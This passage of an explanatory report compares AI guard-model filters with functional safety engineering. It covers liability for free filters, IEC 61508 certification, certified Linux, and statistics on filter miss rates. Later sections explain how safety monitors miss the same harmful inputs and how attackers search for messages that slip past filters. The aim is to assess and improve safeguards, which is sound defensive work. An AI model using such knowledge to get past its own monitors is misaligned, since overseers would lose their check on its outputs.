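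The shop could put its own disclaimer in the chatbot window, but that won't give it much protection against an injured customer's claim. Under the EU directive, no contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the American Law Institute's summary, contractual disclaimers likewise don't bar a valid product liability claim for injuries from a new product. A warning can help against one American claim, failure to warn. As the court in *Garcia* explained, a plaintiff who didn't read a product's warning can't show that a lack of warning caused the injury.

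The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

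The cleaning shop would do no better by blaming its chatbot or pointing to a safety notice elsewhere on its site. But *Moffatt* is weak authority for the worked case. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia whose decisions don't bind other courts. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation and involved C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees, not a physical injury. No chatbot or filter supplier was a party, so the tribunal didn't have to divide the loss among several companies.

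Whether the shop can pass on the cost depends on who made the filter. In Europe it can't recover anything under the directive from a non-commercial lab, whatever the licence says, because the lab isn't liable under the directive. If the maker is a small software business, the directive allows the two companies to agree that the shop won't seek repayment. The directive has no such provision for large companies, and it isn't clear whether an "as is" clause would protect one from a shop's claim. That will depend on national law.

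### Would liability stop people releasing free filters?

The standard objection to liability for free tools is that researchers would stop releasing them. A lab that earns nothing from its guard model couldn't afford to compensate even one seriously injured person.

European lawmakers accepted this argument. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that they excluded non-commercial free software to avoid hampering innovation or research. The injured customer can still get compensation, because the commercial company that built the free component into its product has to pay. This division is sensible because the shop decided to rely on the filter, earns money from the chatbot and can test the filter on its own traffic, none of which is true of the lab.

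The same result is likely in the United States but not guaranteed, because no statute comparable to the EU's exclusion protects the lab. The lab would have to rely on arguments about duty, components and commercial distribution. Even if it won, it might spend more on lawyers than it spent on the model. A short law exempting non-commercial releases would remove that worry without affecting claims against deployers.

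The objection is much weaker when it comes from a large company that promotes its free tool for use in products. Such a company can afford insurance, and it has a business reason to keep releasing tools even if it bears some of the risk. It might still publish less about its tools' failures. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by protecting companies that publish accurate error rates, but they would have to avoid protecting misleading marketing too.

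Holding the deployer liable also doesn't help an injured user if the deployer can't pay. A two-person company can put a free filter in a counselling app, reach thousands of users and go bankrupt after the first serious claim. If the filter came from a non-commercial lab, the directive doesn't let the injured user claim against anyone else over the filter. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such users, but the directive doesn't require them to.

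## How functional safety certification builds trust in a component

Companies that run chemical plants or make trains and machinery often have to show in advance that their protective equipment will work. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that covers this. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998.

Before the 1980s, protective equipment relied on simple electrical relays. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, recalls that many engineers objected when programmable controllers arrived, arguing that software was harder to understand and verify, could hide faults for a long time, and was too easy to change. Critics could say much the same about guard models today. The industry's efforts to answer the engineers' objections led to IEC 61508, which lets companies use software for protection if they can document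 how they specified, built and checked it.

### From a hazard to a safety function

Take a press that stamps metal parts. A worker lays a sheet of metal on the lower die, a heavy ram comes down to shape it, and the worker takes out the finished part. A light curtain, which is a row of infrared beams across the opening, stops the ram if anything breaks a beam. IEC 61508 divides the life of a protective system like this into 16 phases, from first concept to scrapping. (Machine builders usually work from a related standard for their own sector. One of these, IEC 62061, excludes the design of complex programmable parts, according to IEC (2026), so the curtain's maker would normally turn to IEC 61508 for those.)

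The work starts with a hazard analysis of the press without its curtain, to find out what protection the press needs. People who design, run and maintain such machines ask what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. Here the worst event is the ram coming down on a hand. A worker who reaches in hundreds of times a shift will eventually mistime it.

The team then defines a safety function, for example "if anything breaks a beam while the ram is coming down, the ram stops before a hand can reach the die". To design for this, engineers need to know the hand's speed and the ram's stopping time. If a hand moves at 2 metres per second and the ram takes 0.15 seconds to stop, the hand travels 0.3 metres in that time, so the curtain has to be more than 0.3 metres from the die.

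The safety function depends on the controller and the brake as well as the light curtain, and a perfect curtain can't make up for a worn brake. A safety integrity level (SIL) therefore strictly applies to a safety function, not to a device.

### The four safety integrity levels

The team next decides how dependable the function has to be. IEC 61508 has two scales, depending on how often the function has to act:

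| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 up to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 up to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 up to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ up to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 up to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ |

Each safety integrity level (SIL) is ten times stricter than the one before it. Some industries consider SIL 4 unrealistic, though railway signalling relies on it. The draft of the standard's next edition (IEC, 2025) sets 0.00001 as the lowest target probability of failure on demand for a single low-demand system, so a company can't claim a lower one even if its calculations produce it.

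The low-demand scale is for functions that have to act less than once a year on average, such as a valve that cuts off the gas when a boiler's pressure gets too high. The accident rate is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. In Lundteigen's example, a function faces one demand a year and has a probability of failure of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range, so an accident happens about once in 200 years.

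The light curtain belongs on the high-demand scale because workers may break its beams every day. The SIL 2 limit is one dangerous failure per million hours, or one in 250 years for a press that runs 4,000 hours a year. A company with 100 such presses could have a failure every two and a half years, and with workers reaching in all day, an injury would probably follow soon. At SIL 3, the interval across the 100 presses is at least 25 years, so a team that considered the whole factory would probably ask for SIL 3.

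### Design, assessment and later changes

Hardware designers start from data on how often each part fails. Suppose the boiler's valve sticks at a rate λ of once per million hours. If nobody notices until the next test, T hours after the last one, the chance that it has stuck by the end of the interval is about λT, so the average chance over the interval is about λT/2. With a test every year (8,760 hours), this is 0.0044, in the SIL 2 range. If the company tests only every three years, it rises to 0.013, and the same valve is good enough only for SIL 1.

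A broken light curtain on a press can't be left undiscovered for a year, so makers build in circuits that continually test themselves and stop the press when they detect a fault. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for people who assess software, likewise calls for programs that monitor themselves. It also recommends keeping the safety-related part of the software small. If the curtain's software also counted finished parts, its makers would have to treat the counting code as safety software too, unless they could show that it couldn't interfere with the safety functions.

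Before testing the finished software, its makers write a plan that sets the pass and fail criteria, so they can't decide afterwards that a poor result was good enough. The plan has to cover start-up, maintenance and foreseeable misuse as well as normal running. People who didn't develop the software should carry it out.

An independent assessor then examines the evidence. At SIL 1, the assessor can be one person who had no part in the work. SIL 2 requires an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. A large company may have a sufficiently independent organisation in-house, but makers who want a certificate usually hire an outside firm. Lundteigen names exida and the German TÜV companies as internationally recognised choices. The IEC doesn't certify anything itself.

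The maker also writes a safety manual for whoever builds the component into a larger system. According to The 61508 Association, a manual for software should cover:

- the exact version, and the hardware and other software it needs;
- known faults and any requirements the makers haven't met;
- what the software does when something goes wrong;
- the assumptions behind its safety claims, and the rules the buyer must follow;
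- the skills the buyer's engineers need;
- how to report faults and get support.

Some model cards include many of these items, but the manual also has to come with evidence for its claims. The 61508 Association says that software "cannot be used in a safety related system" if nobody can supply such evidence.

The work continues after installation. The factory records failures, checks whether the function still meets its SIL, and provides other protection whenever the curtain is out of service. Anyone who changes the system has to return to the phase of the work that the change affects. Suppose a new brake takes 0.2 seconds to stop the ram. A hand travels 0.4 metres in that time, so an unchanged curtain 0.35 metres from the die no longer protects the worker.

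### Why software gets a different grade

The calculations above are about hardware that fails at random, often because it wears out. Software doesn't wear out. If a programmer made a mistake in the curtain's timing code, every curtain with that code has the mistake from its first day and will fail whenever a situation triggers it. A second copy is no use as a backup because it will fail at the same moment. Engineers call these systematic faults and usually can't reliably estimate in advance how often they will cause failures.

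IEC 61508 therefore grades software by its systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4, which depends on how people built and checked it. A SIL 3 function normally needs software with SC 3. (Designers can sometimes combine weaker elements to reach the required level.) Its recommended techniques get stricter with each level, and The 61508 Association summarises the minimum like this:

| Level | Minimum rigour | Example |
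|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Few or no objective criteria for acceptance | Field trials, tests based on judgement |
| 3 | Objective criteria, where available | Tests that measure how much of the code they exercise |
| 4 | The highest rigour available | Formal proof |

A customer who sees "SC 3" on a certificate learns that an assessor considered the developers' methods strict enough for a SIL 3 function, but not how often the software fails. It is reasonable to expect fewer faults from stricter methods, but the certificate doesn't show how many remain. For guard models, by contrast, researchers publish plenty of error rates, but outside assessments of how developers built the models are rare.

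### Three routes for existing software

Companies often want to reuse software that they or somebody else wrote years ago. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, offers three routes for this, called 1S, 2S and 3S.

Route 1S, compliant development, is for software whose makers followed the standard from the start. They need full records, including requirements, designs, reviews and test results. A buyer can rely on a certificate for such software but has to check that it covers the exact version, the hardware and every part of the software that the product uses. It may, for example, exclude the code that handles network messages.

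Route 2S, "proven in use", relies on a good record in service. For a high-demand function, the hours of service needed are fairly easy to estimate. If dangerous failures happen at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, the company needs enough failure-free hours for this chance to fall to 5%, which happens when λT is about 3. At the SIL 2 limit of one failure per million hours, T is 3 million hours. A thousand presses, each running 4,000 hours a year, would accumulate these hours in nine months. SIL 3 would take seven and a half years. A single dangerous failure during the period would raise the SIL 2 figure to about 4.7 million hours.

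Collecting the operating hours may be easier than meeting the other requirements. The 61508 Association also expects auditable records of how many copies are running, and it doesn't count untraceable blocks of licences because nobody can show that they were used. The company must know which version ran where throughout the period, keep a database of faults that allows for unreported ones, and show that faults are becoming less frequent. The operational profile in the new product must also be similar to the old one.

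IEC (2016) published stricter rules in a technical specification, partly because the 2010 edition had referred readers to requirements in a part of the standard that excludes software. The specification allows proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. The company has to document every combination of inputs, sequence and timing that will occur in the new use, and show that each occurred with the same relative frequency in the old one. The hardware also has to be the same. If the curtain's software had run for ten years on presses where workers never reached in during a stroke, its clean record would provide almost no evidence that it could stop a moving ram. Even a perfect match leaves some doubt, since IEC notes that hidden internal states can make software behave differently when the inputs are identical.

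Route 3S is an assessment of software that nobody developed to the standard and that lacks enough service history. The company largely has to reconstruct the missing evidence:

1. It writes full requirements for what the software must do in the new product, as precisely as for any other safety software at that level.
2. It documents the design in enough detail to check it against those requirements.
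3. It reviews and tests all parts of the code.
4. It removes or disables functions the product doesn't need, or shows that they can't interfere.
5. It identifies the credible ways the software could fail and adds protection against them.

This can be expensive, especially when the original developers have left. Companies can also combine the routes. The 61508 Association gives the example of a program with a long, well-recorded history. Its owner could justify an old release by Route 2S, cover the changes up to the present by Route 3S, and follow the standard for everything after that.

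### What the third edition changes

A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly ready. Voting on Parts 1 to 5 and Part 7 closed on 13 November 2026. Parts 1 to 4, which are mandatory, were still listed as in development after the vote, so the 2010 edition remains the one to follow for now. In *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), the consulting firm Gofore expected the main parts to become official in 2027.

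The main change for reuse is in Part 3, which covers software. IEC (2026) has moved the 2016 rules on proven-in-use claims into the standard itself and extended them to SC 3 and SC 4. A company with an excellent service record could therefore make a claim that the 2016 specification doesn't allow. It would still need a long service record, judging by the seven and a half years in the example above. The proven-in-use annex in Part 7, which gives guidance on techniques, has new wording and examples.

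Other changes affect reused software less directly. IEC distinguishes more clearly in Part 1 between the SIL a function needs and the systematic capability a component has achieved, and adds detail on assessors' independence and people's competence. Part 2 gains requirements on common-cause failures, which IEC has put in an annex. Part 3 gains rules on regression testing, in which developers repeat old tests after a change to see whether they have broken anything. (IEC also defines three classes of AI software in Part 4.)

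Gofore adds that the new edition begins to cover the use of car components in other machines. Makers of mobile machinery have trouble finding complex sensors built to IEC 61508, while the car industry has its own standard and a larger market.

### Cars and medical devices

That car standard, ISO 26262, has four automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. A supplier often develops a component before it knows which car will use it, so the standard lets it build a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, and the carmaker must later check that those assumptions are true. For instance, a supplier of display software might assume that a separate chip will detect a frozen display. If the car has no such chip, the supplier's safety argument doesn't apply to it.

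Philipp Ahmann chairs the technical steering committee of ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety applications. In *Decoding Safe(ty) Linux Architectural Approaches for Critical Systems*, Ahmann (2025) objects to the term "safety element out of context" because suppliers always assume some context. He asks how likely a car is to fall on your head, a risk that is presumably higher for mechanics than for other people.

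ISO 26262 has a procedure for qualifying existing software, but it is suited to fairly simple components. The newer ISO/PAS 8926 is meant to cover complex ones, and Ahmann says it is on its way into the next edition of ISO 26262. He considers the proven-in-use route "very questionable" for open-source software. The standard requires evidence about the same item in a comparable safety context, so Linux's popularity and maturity are not enough, because one company's customised Linux is seldom the same item as another's.

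IEC 62304, the software standard for medical devices, has rules for "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. This means software that wasn't developed for use in a medical device, or older software without adequate development records. A free library from the internet usually qualifies. The device maker can use it but has to record the exact version and plan how to handle updates. If the software's failure could injure someone, the maker also has to specify what the device needs the library to do and what the library requires to run properly, and check any published list of its known faults for ones that could matter.

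These duties are much lighter than those of Route 3S because the device maker doesn't have to reconstruct how somebody else designed the library. They wouldn't be hard to meet for a borrowed filter with a good model card and a public list of bugs, but they would still make one named company responsible for checking.

### Bringing Linux into certified products

The best-known attempt to certify free software for functional safety involves Linux. Thousands of people write it for many different purposes, and they did not develop it to a safety standard.

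An early project called SIL2LinuxMP set out to certify the basic components of a Linux system for industrial computers. *Safety Critical Linux*, from OSADL, the organisation that ran the project, explains that compliant development was impossible because the code already existed and its developers hadn't followed a compliant process. The "proven in use" route was impractical because even a slight change in hardware or software meant starting the data collection over. OSADL therefore relied mainly on a third approach, which it calls "compliant non-compliant development". The project would argue that Linux's development process was in some ways equivalent to a compliant one, then fill the gaps with extra testing. OSADL also warned against considering the Linux kernel (its core program) safe just because so many people use it, a warning that applies equally to a guard model's download count.

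Building on this work, the Linux Foundation launched ELISA in February 2019 with Arm, BMW Car IT, Toyota and two other companies as founding members (Olin, 2019, *The Linux Foundation Launches ELISA Project Enabling Linux In Safety-Critical Systems*). Its members share methods, tools and documents that help companies get their own Linux-based products certified. ELISA states that it does not produce a safe version of Linux and cannot relieve anyone of "responsibilities, legal obligations and liabilities".

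Most companies avoid certifying the whole kernel. According to Ahmann, they combine Linux with smaller certified components because full certification is technically difficult and expensive. A car's instrument display might run on ordinary Linux while a small certified program checks that the warning lights are correct and puts the system into a safe state if they aren't. emlix describes a commercial product, EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications, that follows a similar principle and places "no reliance" on the kernel for safety.

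This approach works well when the safe state is simple, such as switching off the display, and a small program can distinguish correct behavior from incorrect. But as Ahmann puts it, "Someone has to do the safety work anyway", and a buyer has to find out which component does it. He warns that no standard controls how marketing departments use phrases such as "safety Linux", so buyers should read the certificate.

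### Red Hat's certified system

Red Hat, which also packages NeMo Guardrails, chose the harder approach of getting parts of Linux itself certified. In 2021 it announced plans for a Linux system for cars with continuous safety certification, and it reached certification in stages. exida's *Red Hat Achieves Major Milestone for In-Vehicle Linux w/ Functional Safety Certification* (2024) announced a certificate for a single library of mathematical functions. exida's *Red Hat Reaches Key Milestone in Push to Functional Safety Certification* (2025) announced one in January for mixed criticality, the running of safety-critical and ordinary programs side by side. In May 2025, Red Hat announced that exida had certified Red Hat In-Vehicle Operating System as a safety element out of context, to ASIL B under the 2018 edition of ISO 26262.

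According to Red Hat's data sheet, the certificate covers only selected parts of the kernel, such as memory management, scheduling and networking, and some system programs and a subset of the standard C library. It applies only to particular hardware, starting with one Renesas chip. A carmaker can run other Linux software on the same system, but not as part of a safety function. ASIL B is the second-lowest of four levels. Ahmann regards it as the typical target when Linux itself performs the safety function, and says that such a system can shut down or restart safely after a fault but can't yet keep operating through one.

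Red Hat followed an approach in line with ISO/PAS 8926 for pre-existing software. It says it worked on "developing and validating" this approach with exida, the firm that also issued the certificate. This overlap may have been unavoidable for something so new, and exida is an accredited certifier, but the assessment would be more convincing if a second firm had reached the same conclusion.

The duties after certification are divided roughly like this:

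| Party | Duty |
|---|---|
| Red Hat | Supplies signed packages and safety guidance, fixes bugs and security holes, and supports continued certification |
| Carmaker | Meets the assumptions of use, uses Red Hat's packages, builds safety-critical programs with the approved compiler, checks anything it adds, and shows that the complete system is safe |
| Linux's original developers | None under the certificate |

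Anyone may read and change Linux's source code, but a carmaker that compiles its own copy of Red Hat's system no longer meets the conditions for using the certified version. Regular updates could cause the same problem if nobody reassessed them. *Red Hat's Safety-Certified OS, Strategic Ecosystem Drive SDV Revolution* (Murrali, 2025) reports that Red Hat plans maintenance patches every quarter, a minor release every year and a major one every three years. Red Hat therefore has to keep the safety evidence up to date for as long as it supports the product.

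A company with enough money and engineers chose a fixed version of Linux, stated what it was safe for, had an outsider check the evidence and took on the upkeep. This didn't require Linux's developers to promise anything. Customers pay for the company's work through a subscription that includes a warranty, which is a big improvement on the "as is" terms of most free software.

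## Testing a guard model against functional safety requirements

An engineer could treat a guard model as a safety function, like the light curtain on a press, and compare its miss rate with the limits for each safety integrity level (SIL). This is only an analogy, because SIL failure figures suit hardware that fails at random, such as a boiler valve, and were not made for classifier errors. A guard model that misses a harmful reply would probably miss the same reply again.

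The IEC's usual approach to software, which grades how strictly people developed it, doesn't fit well either. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns, "but not what it will learn". Strict development is therefore weaker evidence about a guard model than about ordinary code. Comparison with the failure figures still gives a rough idea of how far today's filters are from even the lowest level.

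### One filter

In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful English replies. If its miss rate of 0.31 is treated as a probability of failure on demand, the filter would reduce the number of harmful replies that reach users by a factor of about 3.2. SIL 1 requires a probability below 0.1, or a factor of more than 10, so the filter would need to catch more than 90% of harmful replies. In the seven other languages Meta tested, the factor is only about 1.8.

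These figures use the low-demand scale, which is meant for safety functions needed less than once a year. A chatbot that writes 10,000 replies a day, 100 of them unsafe, needs its filter 100 times a day. If the filter misses 31 of those, it fails about 1.3 times an hour, while the SIL 1 limit on the high-demand scale is one failure in 100,000 hours. That comparison is too harsh because most missed replies injure nobody, but the low-demand scale is clearly the more lenient of the two.

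Some guard models do better. Qwen3Guard's 94.9% on the easy prompts of BELLS-O corresponds to a risk reduction factor of about 20, which is nominally in the SIL 1 range. But judging replies is harder than judging prompts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) compares a prompt guard and a reply guard of the same size on three benchmarks. On one of them, the F1 score was 95.9% for prompts and 71.9% for replies. If precision and recall were equal, the reply guard missed about 28% of the harmful replies, hardly better than Llama Guard 4. In *TRACE*, 14 of 18 guard models also did best on prompts. A deployer who needs an output filter therefore can't rely on a figure for prompts.

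### Two filters

Engineers often combine two weak protections to get a stronger one. If two filters each have a miss rate of 0.31 and make their mistakes independently, the fraction of harmful replies that gets past both is 0.31 × 0.31, or about 0.096, which is just within the SIL 1 range.

Real protections often share some causes of failure. Engineers describe this with the beta factor, β, which is the share of one component's failures that come from a cause affecting both. If p is the miss rate of each filter, shared causes make both filters miss βp of the harmful replies. The other misses, (1 − β)p for each filter, coincide only by chance. The combined miss rate is therefore:

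(1 − β)²p² + βp

| β | Both filters miss | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.096 | 10.4 times |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 9.2 times |
| 0.2 | 0.124 | 8.1 times |
| 0.46 | 0.171 | 5.9 times |

The pair falls outside SIL 1 as soon as β exceeds about 0.03. The values 0.1 and 0.2 are assumptions, but 0.46 comes from a measurement. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested language models as judges of actions proposed by AI agents. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. Together they would have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.46. These were general-purpose models checking actions, so the figure is only a rough guide to guard models checking text.

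Yang got a much better result by combining a judge with a set of fixed rules. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions and the judge alone missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. A deployer may therefore gain more by adding a different kind of filter than by adding a second model.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors, four of them guard models, on 647 harmful requests. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Karne also tested pairs that blocked any request either monitor flagged. With false alarms held to 1%, no pair did better than the best single monitor.

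The chatbot's own safety training shares some of these weaknesses. Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the chatbot would have refused than of those it would have answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Suppose a chatbot would answer 100 of every 1,000 harmful requests, and an input filter with 69% overall recall catches the other 900 at twice the rate. The filter then catches only about 36 of the 100, so 64 harmful requests get an answer, compared with the 31 a developer would expect if the filter and the chatbot failed independently.

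### Why filters miss the same things

Guard models often share training data, as ShieldGemma and the early versions of Llama Guard do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and also when they are individually accurate. Replacing two weak filters with two strong ones should reduce each filter's misses, but a larger share of those misses may coincide.

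Unrelated filters can still fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gave this explanation for ordinary programs. Suppose half of all harmful replies are easy to spot and half are hard, and two unrelated filters each miss 2% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, or 31% overall. Even if the filters' mistakes are independent within each half, the share of harmful replies that gets past both is (0.02² + 0.60²)/2, or about 18%, nearly twice the 9.6% that multiplying the overall rates would give.

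Knight and Leveson found such overlap in conventional software when they ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reports that the versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, but failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap between AI models comes from difficult inputs:

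- Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven safeguards around a language model. Taking into account how easily each harmful request succeeded without safeguards removed 71% of the association between safeguards, excluding pairs with the guard model.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence predicted fewer than one. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.
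- Yang's estimate for judges of agents' actions ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on how difficulty and misses were defined.

The tasks and measures differ, so these figures don't directly contradict one another. The reason filters fail together matters to a deployer choosing a second one. A filter from an unrelated developer should help a lot if the cause is shared training data, but much less if some harmful text is simply hard to recognise.

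Adding more models to a panel soon stops helping. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.391, the panel has about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models would never raise this above 2.6. Models also share errors in medicine. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that many of the high-risk errors made by three-model panels were unanimous.

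A second filter can still be worth having. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that using several different versions of a program brings some gain in reliability. At a β of 0.46, the second filter in the table cuts misses from 31% to 17%. But the deployer has to measure the benefit on the assembled system, because in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, estimates from testing each layer separately were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to tell.

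### How many tests it takes

A deployer could try to demonstrate a low miss rate by showing that the filter catches every item in a set of harmful test items. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching n items in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below p, the deployer needs this chance to be at most 5%, so n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up.

Harmful items for the test have to come from somewhere. If 1% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe, people have to read about 100 replies to find each one:

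| Level | Miss rate must be below | Tests without a miss | Replies to read | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 2,900 | 48 hours |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 29,900 | 498 hours |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 299,500 | 4,992 hours |

The deployer can't save time by reading only what the filter flags, because that would leave out the items it misses.

A filter good enough for SIL 1 can easily fail the 29-item test, which allows no misses. If its true miss rate is 5%, it has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 items. The deployer can allow one miss by increasing the test to 46 items. At its published miss rate, Llama Guard 4 would have about one chance in 47,000 of passing the 29-item test.

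These numbers are small by the standards of aircraft software, the main concern of the two 1993 papers. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would be expected after more than a million years of testing one copy, or 114 years of testing 10,000 copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that without other evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000.

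A guard model tested against SIL 1 or SIL 2 avoids most of this problem, because the target is much easier and the model can process thousands of test items in the time it takes a person to read a few. Butler and Finelli accepted that fast testing makes high reliability easier to measure, but noted that somebody must also decide whether each answer is correct. For a guard model, this takes much longer than running the tests.

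According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software and highly recommends it when validating the software side of a SIL 4 system. The standard also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### When the tests don't match live use

The formula works only if the test items resemble a random sample of the harmful items the filter will meet. Suppose a filter misses 2% of harmful replies in English and 40% in Turkish, and 30% of a product's harmful replies are in Turkish and the rest in English. The overall miss rate is 13.4%, which is too high for SIL 1. But if the deployer tests only English replies, the filter has a 56% chance of catching all 29 test items.

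Published tests suggest that such mismatches can be large. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models. The one with the best overall score correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Its score on the public prompts was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones. The drop doesn't prove that the model had memorised the public prompts, because the new ones may have been harder as well as unfamiliar.

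*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop for an open prompt injection detector, whose F1 score fell from 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data to 0.000 on an unseen set of 200 items. The unseen set consists of harmful and harmless requests, which aren't necessarily prompt injections, so part of the drop may come from testing the detector on a task it wasn't built for. A deployer who used it for that task would still have no protection.

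Attackers cause a more serious problem because they search for inputs that pass instead of sampling at random. If a filter misses 1% of harmful messages, even an attacker who blindly tries 299 varied ones has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The same calculation gave the deployer 95% confidence after 299 successful tests. Real attackers also learn from each failure and can share messages that get through.

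A guard model may not have a single miss rate. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the guard model cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%, but a second kind succeeded 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the effort. A test using only the first kind would have overstated the protection against the second.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) describes a method that offers a stronger guarantee, a high-confidence upper limit on the risk of a language model's output. But it defines risk by a guard model's verdicts, so the limit doesn't account for harmful text that the guard model misses.

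A deployer might also want to count the developer's good record as evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's estimate, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known about it, it has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding again. A lab whose last five filters all met their target would have a 6/7, or about 86%, chance with the next one. This assumes that the new filter is similar to the old ones, which is hard to show when the data and base model have changed. Littlewood and Strigini found that adding a good record to good test results helps, but not dramatically.

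### No agreed definition of harm

People don't agree on what counts as harmful text the way they can agree on whether a hand has broken a light beam. *AprielGuard* (2025), which introduces a guard model, notes that datasets and models often define their safety categories in incompatible ways. It therefore compares models only on broad yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is a safety risk.

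Uncertain labels also limit what a test can establish. Alotaibi and Ahmed used two automated graders to judge whether responses were harmful, and in samples of 120, the graders disagreed on 13% to 23% of responses. When the researchers sent one grader the same material twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. Labels this inconsistent would make it very hard to demonstrate a miss rate below 1%.

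A company can write down exactly which replies its own filter must stop without a universal definition of harm, just as the makers of a light curtain don't define danger in general. Careful labelling also helps. Young's annotators reached an agreement score of 0.89 on the new prompts, where 1 is perfect.

This works less well for broad categories such as hate or bad medical advice, where a written policy leaves many borderline cases. Test designers can remove disputed cases, as in one of Yang's test sets, which left out 31 of 224 cases because an independent annotator disagreed with the original label. The scores then depend less on disputed labels, but the live system still has to classify such cases.

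### Hazards that depend on context

Whether a command is safe can depend on the state of the plant. "Open valve 3" is routine when a tank is empty but may be disastrous when it is full of acid. If the text doesn't include that state, even a perfect reader can't tell whether the command is safe. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) deals with this problem in typed commands to industrial controllers.

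Chatbots have the same difficulty with people. A nurse and a depressed teenager might ask an identical question about the maximum dose of a drug. Young mentions CASE-Bench, a benchmark that takes context into account and whose results showed significant mismatches between people's judgments and language models' responses.

Conventional safety functions use sensors to check the conditions that determine whether an action is safe. A controller can read the level in a tank before it opens the valve, and an AI product could pass that reading to the filter along with the command. Reliable information about a user's age or state of mind is much harder to get. A company can narrow the possibilities by restricting who uses the product, for example to nurses who log in at a hospital, but this doesn't work for a chatbot open to the public.

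### No obvious safe state

A factory press with a light-beam sensor stops when something breaks the beam, and a stopped press can't crush anyone's hand. But blocking a chatbot's reply can itself do harm, because a person who writes about suicide and gets an error message may not try to talk about it again.

With a false positive rate of 11% on English replies, Llama Guard 4 would block 110 of every 1,000 harmless replies to people in distress. A stricter filter would block more. According to Meta's model card, reproduced by NVIDIA, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering in some internal tests but also led to more refusals. Extra layers add to the problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full set of safeguards refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from tests of the separate layers.

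A designer can choose a better fallback than silence, such as a fixed message with a crisis line's number or a transfer to a trained person. With a transfer, the safety function includes the person, just as the function on the press includes the brake. If the filter has 69% recall and staff respond in time to 80% of the cases it passes on, the function succeeds in 0.69 × 0.80, or about 55%, of cases. That reduces the risk by a factor of 2.2, compared with 3.2 for the filter alone.

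How testers count such transfers also matters. In Yang's study, some judges could send an action to a human for review, and five conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted this as a catch or a miss. Counting it as a catch is fair only if someone is there to review the action.

### Retraining and other changes

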